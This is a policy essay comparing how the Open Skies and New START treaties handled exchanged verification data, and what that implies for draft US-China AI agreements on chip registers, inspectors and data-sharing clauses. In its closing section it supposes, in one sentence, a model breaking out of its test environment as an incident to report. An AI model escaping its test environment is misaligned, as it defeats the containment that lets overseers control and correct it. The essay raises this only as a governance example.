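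The existing rules were less clear than that reply suggested. Article IX provides for making data available to "States Parties", which strongly implies that non-members should not get it, but it doesn't expressly forbid a member to show a picture to a former member. An ally could argue that discussing Russian deployments with the United States served the treaty's aim of preventing conflict. Once the ally had shared the information, the use clause would not have protected Russia, because the United States was no longer a party. A short clause banning members from giving data to any non-member would have settled the question.

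Russia announced in January 2021 that it would begin leaving the Open Skies Treaty, and its withdrawal took effect that December. GKToday's *Treaty on Open Skies*, a summary on an Indian exam-preparation site, lists concerns about data handling among Russia's reasons. The United States had the best satellites of any member, so it could have learned little from its allies' images. Russia may have cared more about reciprocity, since the United States might still see images of Russia while Russian aircraft could no longer fly over the United States.

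### Checking what happens to a copy

Russia would have had trouble verifying the guarantees even if it had received them. A German officer could show an American colleague an image on a screen without sending a file, or an analyst could use the image to correct a map and share only the map. The treaty requires each member to list the people who carry out flights and monitor film processing, up to 400 of them, and other members can reject names. It doesn't require a list of the analysts who later study the images.

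The Open Skies Consultative Commission, where members discuss compliance, decides by consensus, so a government accused of misusing images can block any finding against itself. The treaty also gives the commission no power to search a member's computers.

Checking how governments use the data would be easier if they never received copies. The European overseers of SWIFT data can check each search because the Treasury keeps the data in one system that logs its analysts' searches. Members of a chip agreement could likewise keep location records on a jointly supervised server and let governments query it. If governments insisted on copies, the supervisor could make tiny changes to each one, such as rounding the times differently, to help trace a leaked file to its source. These changes would do nothing about a government that secretly misused its own copy.

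### Missile telemetry under New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also provided for an exchange of missile telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, says telemetry gives valuable insight into a missile's capabilities. Chip telemetry is also data that equipment produces about itself, and an expert may learn more from it than the owner would like.

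New START required less telemetry than its predecessor, START I, which had covered nearly every test. The two sides agreed each year how many launches to cover, up to five each, and the launching country chose which ones. The Daily Signal complained that American negotiators had turned the exchange from a means of verification into a gesture of openness. The two sides exchanged data on one launch each for 2011 and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*, agreed to do the same for 2012.

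Under the telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a country testing a missile first announced the radio frequencies the missile would use. It could not encrypt data that it might later provide. After the test, it handed over a recording with an explanation of how to read it. The other side could buy the playback machine and send up to 14 people for training. A country could encrypt all the data from a launch it didn't intend to offer for exchange.

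The annex excluded all data from the re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The second agreement in a collection that begins with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) also required the two governments to provide data from only part of each flight. Coverage normally started when the first-stage engine ignited, and it ended with the command to separate the mechanism that releases the warheads. Russia had worried that the data would help American missile defences. In December 2009 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, suggested that if the Americans wanted data on Russian missiles, they should share data on their defences. The final text didn't forbid the Americans to use telemetry for missile defence, but it excluded some of the data that would have been most useful for it.

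The commission, a joint body that handled questions about carrying out the treaty, applied the same approach to inspections. Inspectors could bring neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Under a 2017 agreement, a detector that turned out to measure any other kind of radiation counted as broken and had to leave the country. Other kinds of radiation can reveal details of a warhead's design.

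Another agreement covered American Trident missiles, whose warheads the Americans hid under a cover during inspections. Russian inspectors needed to know that the cover was in the same position as in an earlier demonstration. The Americans measured its height above the third-stage motor twice while the inspectors watched, and the average had to be within three centimetres of an agreed figure. The inspectors learned the height without seeing the warheads. A chip inspectorate could similarly compare one measurement from a data centre with an agreed limit while the rest stayed hidden.

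### What each side could publish

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, created a large database of missiles, launchers and bases. Article VII let each country publish data about its own weapons and total numbers for both sides, but both had to agree before either published other information obtained while carrying out the treaty. The article specifically protected geographic coordinates, site diagrams and the unique identifiers of individual weapons.

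New START's confidentiality rules restricted release "to the public". Similarly, under START I, the U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* barred each country from releasing the other's telemetry to the public unless they agreed otherwise. New START's rules still allowed the Pentagon to give a Russian base diagram to the officers who choose nuclear targets, and Russia could do the same with an American one.

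| Point | Open Skies | New START, 2011–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | The treaty's purposes only, which are broad | None stated for exchanged data |
| Access | Any member can request copies | The two governments; the public by agreement |
| Retention | No general deletion date | No general deletion date |
| Oversight | Commission of all members, by consensus | Joint US-Russian commission |
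| Exceptions | None to the use clause | Own data and total numbers can be published |
| Consequences of breach | None written for misuse | None written for misuse |

### Suspension and expiry

New START inspections had been on hold since the pandemic began in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia closed its nuclear sites to American inspectors. According to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), Russia argued that Western sanctions over Ukraine had made its own inspections in the United States impossible by closing airspace and complicating visas and payments. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits on warheads. Russia stopped supplying treaty data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and, that June, began withholding its own notifications and telemetry in response.

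New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. When those six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep the limits and the United States had declined. On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals.

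Both governments still hold the information they received. New START's main text has no survival clause, a provision that keeps certain duties in force after an agreement ends. The commission's first six agreements, which cover matters such as telemetry and tamper seals, applied only "so long as the Treaty remains in force". When the treaty expired, Russia stated that the two sides were "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations", according to NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*. Officials were presumably thinking of missile numbers, but taken literally, the statement would also free the United States to publish diagrams of Russian bases.

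General treaty law may preserve some protection after a treaty ends. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the end of a treaty frees the parties from performing it further but doesn't affect rights, obligations or legal situations that they created by carrying it out. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Russia could argue that it gave the United States each diagram on condition of secrecy, and that the condition still applies. The United States could answer that secrecy is a continuing duty, so it counts as further performance and ended with the treaty. No court seems to have decided this question for arms control data.

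The same article applies when one country leaves a treaty that others keep. The United States has images of Russia from before 2020, and Russia has images of the United States. The Open Skies treaty requires six months' notice and a conference of members when one leaves, but it has no rule on the departing state's archive. The argument that the limit on using the data survives withdrawal is somewhat stronger than under New START, because the Open Skies text attaches that limit directly to the data. But a former member no longer has to answer complaints in the commission.

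In practice, each country's own secrecy laws probably provide most of the protection for the exchanged New START data. US classification rules have long presumed that disclosing information a foreign government supplied in confidence would harm national security. Both governments also have reason not to publish the data, since each could retaliate by publishing the other's secrets. Neither is publicly known to have published the other's data since the treaty expired. Secrecy laws and fear of retaliation discourage publication, but they don't discourage either government from using the data to plan an attack.

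A chip agreement could avoid the problem by adding one sentence: "The limits on use and disclosure continue to apply to all data received under this agreement after a party withdraws or the agreement ends." It could also require the parties to return or destroy detailed records, although nobody could prove that every copy was gone. The overseers and the complaints procedure would also have to remain in place, or the added sentence would be as hard to enforce as Article IX has been.

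### Why satellites may spy

New START also protected each side's right to verify compliance using its national technical means, such as satellites and radar. Under Article X, neither side could interfere with the other's means or hide its own weapons in ways that made verification harder, although each could keep its usual covers at missile bases. Washington and Moscow first made such promises in 1972. These promises lapsed with New START, so only general international law now restricts either country from blinding the other's satellites.

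Article X didn't limit what else a satellite could photograph. A satellite passing over a missile silo could also photograph the air-defence battery beside it, and analysts could use both pictures in a war plan. Neither side could have stopped this. To prove that its satellites photographed only permitted sites, a government would have had to reveal where they pointed and how much detail they could capture, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

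States have more control over data they hand over than over what satellites collect, because they can refuse to provide it. The data they provide can also include things satellites can't see, such as the identifier on a missile inside its canister. It therefore makes sense that treaties accept satellite spying but attach conditions to a site diagram. The conditions can differ even for the same signal. When data from a Russian missile launch might be exchanged, the missile broadcast it unencrypted, so an American ship nearby could record it. Russia might deliver a recording of the same flight months later. The rule on publication clearly covered Russia's recording, but it is less clear whether it covered the ship's.

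### A ban on intelligence use

A chip treaty that banned all "intelligence use" of inspection data could prevent verification. The people who can read missile telemetry or compare aerial photographs mostly work for intelligence agencies, as do many of the experts a chip inspectorate would need. The treaty should instead ban specific acts, such as choosing military targets, planning a break-in to a network or recruiting a data centre's staff. Intelligence agencies could then still use the data to check for cheating.

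Even a carefully worded ban would be difficult to enforce, because an accused government could claim that it got the information through spying that states already tolerate. If a missile hit a declared data centre, the attacker could say that its satellites had found the building, which would often be true for a large one. Russia could have said the same about an American port. The ban would be most useful for details that a government could hardly have learned any other way, such as chip serial numbers or customers' names. If those turned up in a blacklist or a hacking operation, investigators would have reason to suspect that the declared data had been misused.

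## Draft AI agreements and their clauses on verification data

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty would give the American and Chinese governments nearly everything its inspectors learned, and would not forbid them to use that information for espionage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the draft's fifteen articles with a commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until it is safe. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

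### What the inspectors would hold

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for most runs above 10²². Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility.

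A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections, and an Executive Council would supervise that body. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed.

| Data | Who would receive it | Protection in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip clusters: location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, updated at least every 90 days | Technical Body, then the US and China | General duty to protect secrets |
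| Code and data for training runs that need approval | Technical Body; US and Chinese inspectors on site | Logged, supervised access; inspectors may not take data away |
| Copies of a model during and after training | Technical Body, on request | Other states need the owner's permission to use the model |
| Camera footage, power readings and workload declarations | Technical Body, then the US and China | Less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites |
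| Interviews with AI researchers | US and Chinese interviewers, who report to the Council | As much confidentiality as possible |
| Whistleblowers' names | Technical Body or a government | Disclosure only when strictly necessary |

Article X requires the Technical Body to take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, much as the IAEA must. But under paragraph 4(b), the Body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". Scher and colleagues expect that neither country would trust the Body's conclusions, so each would want to do its own analysis.

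Other members would get much less information. Brazil, for example, would have to declare its data centres to the Technical Body, which would pass the addresses to the United States and China. Brazil would have no clear right to see the American or Chinese registers, though the Council could show it sensitive information when inviting it to a discussion.

### Tips from spies and insiders

The draft relies heavily on national intelligence. Its definition of national technical means includes "cyber" and signals capabilities as well as satellites, and members promise not to interfere with each other's use of these means if that use complies with international law. New START contained a similar promise, but it mainly protected satellites and radar. An American agency that had hacked into a Chinese data centre to look for banned training could argue that China had promised not to interfere with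 the intrusion. China would reply that hacking breaks international law, and the draft doesn't settle whether it does.

Governments could also send intelligence to the Technical Body, but paragraph 4(b) covers all information the Body "receives or generates". If the United States handed over an intercept about a hidden Chinese cluster, the Body would apparently have to show it to China, which could then work out how the Americans got it. According to the commentary, the Body must convince intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal. That would be very hard under the unfiltered sharing rule, and American officials would probably withhold their best evidence. The one-way rule that UNMOVIC used in Iraq would avoid the problem.

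Whistleblowers face the same contradiction. The draft grants them asylum, bans retaliation and cancels any contract that would keep them quiet. It also treats unauthorised disclosure of their names as a violation. But if a Chinese engineer told the Technical Body about a secret cluster, one paragraph would require the Body to protect her name and another would require it to withhold nothing from China. A lawyer could argue that the specific rule overrides the general one, but few engineers would risk prison on that argument. Her best protection is the draft's option of reporting anonymously, which would leave the Body with no name to disclose.

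### Other proposals

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most later work is about how to detect violations.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect secret data centres or training runs. They count whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence as national technical means, because a government can use them without the suspected country's consent. The data could then stay with national agencies, and national law would govern their use. To encourage whistleblowers, Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which pays 10 to 30% of the penalties that a tip leads to. They also suggest regular interviews with staff, since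 a government might stop employees from contacting inspectors. Interviewing everyone would also keep informers from standing out.

Using customs and bank records in this way would itself be a secondary use. Importers describe their cargo so that officials can charge duty, and banks report suspicious payments to help catch money launderers. Some of these records already have strict purpose limits. The US Treasury, for example, couldn't search for AI chip purchases in the SWIFT data it receives from Europe, because its agreement with the EU covers only terrorism.

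*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, including the Institute's draft. Seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, five protect whistleblowers and four include kill switches. Two of the eight are 2025 reports, one from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and one by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, with authors from the US research institute RAND. Both include the registry, inspectors, whistleblower protections and human intelligence, and Baker's also includes cyber or signals intelligence.

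The comparison covers technical feasibility and leaves out legal and sovereignty problems, so it doesn't record who could read each registry or for how long. A registry that every member downloads would get the same mark as a sealed file that inspectors open only when a chip goes missing.

### Whether hardware could replace the rules

Some engineers want to make misuse of the data impossible instead of just forbidding it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. The devices in a data centre could combine their records into one signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train. The statement wouldn't give the exact number or describe the model. If someone tampered with the case, the device would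 erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything. The design would be public, so experts from any country could check it for back doors.

People who would rely on such hardware can point out that clauses on how data may be used are nearly impossible to enforce against an intelligence service. Russia, for example, could not have checked how a German analyst used an Open Skies image. A neutral inspector who reported only conclusions would solve the problem, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers trusted. A device that each power can test for itself requires less trust. A government also can't misuse data it never receives, even if a less scrupulous leader takes office later.

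The first argument for keeping the rules is that chips already in use have no device for reporting to an inspectorate. Without a list of all chips, the inspectorate can't know that none are missing. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access at first. They cite an estimate that secure on-chip monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate appeared.

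The location and ownership of chips would also remain sensitive, even if the chips reported them discreetly. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a catalogue by the research group Epoch AI, which used satellite images, permits and company documents to find large data centres. Epoch located the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and traced about 78% of the chips to an owner. Intelligence agencies surely know more. But satellites reliably detect only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, whereas the Institute's draft would register every cluster larger than 16. The register would therefore reveal many small and medium-sized sites that a foreign government would struggle to find by satellite.

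Hardware could eventually replace many of the rules on workload data, but it is a poor substitute for rules on the register. Hardware would also bring back the problem of remote shut-offs, because in Petrie and colleagues' design a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. The designers suggest that a group of states could control the updates jointly. This would stop one government from blocking chips alone, but it would not stop a group of allies from doing so together, so the agreement would still need to limit the reasons for blocking a chip.

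### Dangers that inspectors find by chance

A strict purpose limit could stop an inspectorate from reporting a grave danger that it wasn't looking for. Suppose inspectors read the data for a medium-sized training run and find that the company is teaching a model to design a contagious virus. The run is within the size limit and uses approved methods. Under the Institute's draft, the inspectors could refuse to approve it, but it is less clear whether they could warn anyone outside the inspectorate.

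The draft's Director-General may share details with governments or the public if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of "human extinction from advanced AI". A virus that killed a million people would not meet that test. If the treaty also limited all use of the data to checking compliance, officials who knew about the virus would have to break the treaty or let people die. They would almost certainly break it, and might then take its other limits less seriously.

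The usual remedy is an exception for grave dangers, but officials tend to stretch such exceptions. If "grave danger" included ordinary crime, inspectors would in effect be working for the police, and companies would have more reason to keep them out. A narrower model is the US surveillance court's 2009 exception for imminent threats to life, which required a prompt report to the court. An AI treaty could let inspectors report an imminent threat to many lives found during an authorised check. It could also forbid them to search for such threats, and require whoever received the warning to use it only to prevent the harm.

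Privacy-preserving hardware would avoid this dilemma only because nobody would find the virus. A chip that reports only the size of a training run reveals nothing about the run's subject. This is a drawback of collecting less data, but inspectors who read everything would cause more leaks.

### Rewriting the sharing clause

Paragraph 4(b) of Article X is the most important clause for secondary use because it sends the inspectorate's files to two governments. The table covers this clause and related parts of the draft, with suggested wording for each gap in the last column.

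| Point | What the draft provides | Wording that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | The information is "to support" US and Chinese verification, with no ban on other uses | "Recipients may use this information only to assess compliance or to carry out a Protective Action under Article XII. They may not use it to enter a network, recruit a source on another subject, or gain an advantage in trade." |
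| Access | The whole of both governments | "Each recipient shall list the people who may read the information. It may not pass it to anyone else without the consent of the Party that supplied it. Whistleblowers' identities and intelligence from Parties are exempt from paragraph 4(b)." |
| Retention | No limit | "Recipients shall delete each register two years after a newer one replaces it, unless it is evidence in an open dispute. The Technical Body shall keep one sealed copy." |
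| Oversight | The Executive Council, whose first members are the two recipients | "Recipients shall consult registers on the Technical Body's server, which logs every search. Reviewers from states outside the Council shall examine the log." |
| Exceptions | The Director-General may disclose details to reduce the risk of extinction | "Inspectors may also report an imminent threat to many lives that they find during an authorised check. They shall inform the reviewers by the next working day." |
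| Consequences of breach | Disclosing a whistleblower's name is a violation; no specific rule on other misuse | "Any use contrary to this Article is a violation. A Council member may not vote on a complaint against itself." |

The purpose limit is the hardest to write because the draft treats the location of chips partly as targeting information. The commentary says that moving chips into fewer places makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Article XII would let a state sabotage, seize or bomb a data centre as a last resort if it had credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence. The draft cites the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 among its precedents for such "Protective Actions". A complete ban on using the register to choose targets would contradict Article XII.

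Article XII has its own purpose limit, which bars states from using a Protective Action as a pretext for regime change, seizing territory or resources, or "broader military objectives". An attacker must also publish a statement explaining the action and identifying its targets. The treaty could require that statement to list any inspection data the attacker used, so the Council could compare the data with what the attacker hit. This would discourage a government from using the register to bomb a rival's ordinary cloud business, but it wouldn't reassure a state that expects its enemies to lie about their evidence.

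The two powers would also resist the server rule. They want their own copies because they don't trust the Technical Body, and a log of their searches would show the Body which sites they suspected. They could perhaps copy the register's totals and look up addresses only on the server. If they insisted on full copies, the reviewers could check only the searches that the two powers chose to show them.

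Retention is easier to address. If each government received a register every 90 days, it would have about 40 after ten years, enough to chart the growth of every rival's computing power. Inspectors need old entries to trace missing chips, so the Technical Body would keep a sealed copy. The draft also lets a member withdraw with twelve months' notice but, like New START, has no survival clause covering the data that the departing member keeps.

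The Council's voting rule may matter most. The Council acts only by consensus, so under the present draft the United States or China could probably block a finding that it had misused the data. Neither is likely to give up that veto. A written ban on misuse would still let Brazil accuse either country of breaking a specific promise, which it could not do under the present text.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

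The United States and China are not yet negotiating over verification. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that these arrangements have no verification or enforcement mechanisms. It compares them to the voluntary steps Washington and Moscow took to prevent misunderstandings during the Cold War.

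In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the same aims for the talks in Shenzhen later that month. None of these aims would require either country to declare its chips or admit an inspector.

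Even a warning gives the other side information it could misuse. If Washington reported that an American model had broken out of its test environment, Beijing would learn about a weakness in an American laboratory. The published aims don't include a rule on what the recipient may do with a warning. Intelligence is also part of the dialogue's appeal. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who said that such talks offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. The two governments could start with a narrow promise not to exploit a weakness the other has reported.

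The two countries may need broader rules well before they sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages leading from today's talks to a full agreement and beyond. In the second stage, the countries would confidentially tell each other the locations and capacities of the data centres that run their most consequential AI systems. They would begin negotiating limits and inspections only in the third.
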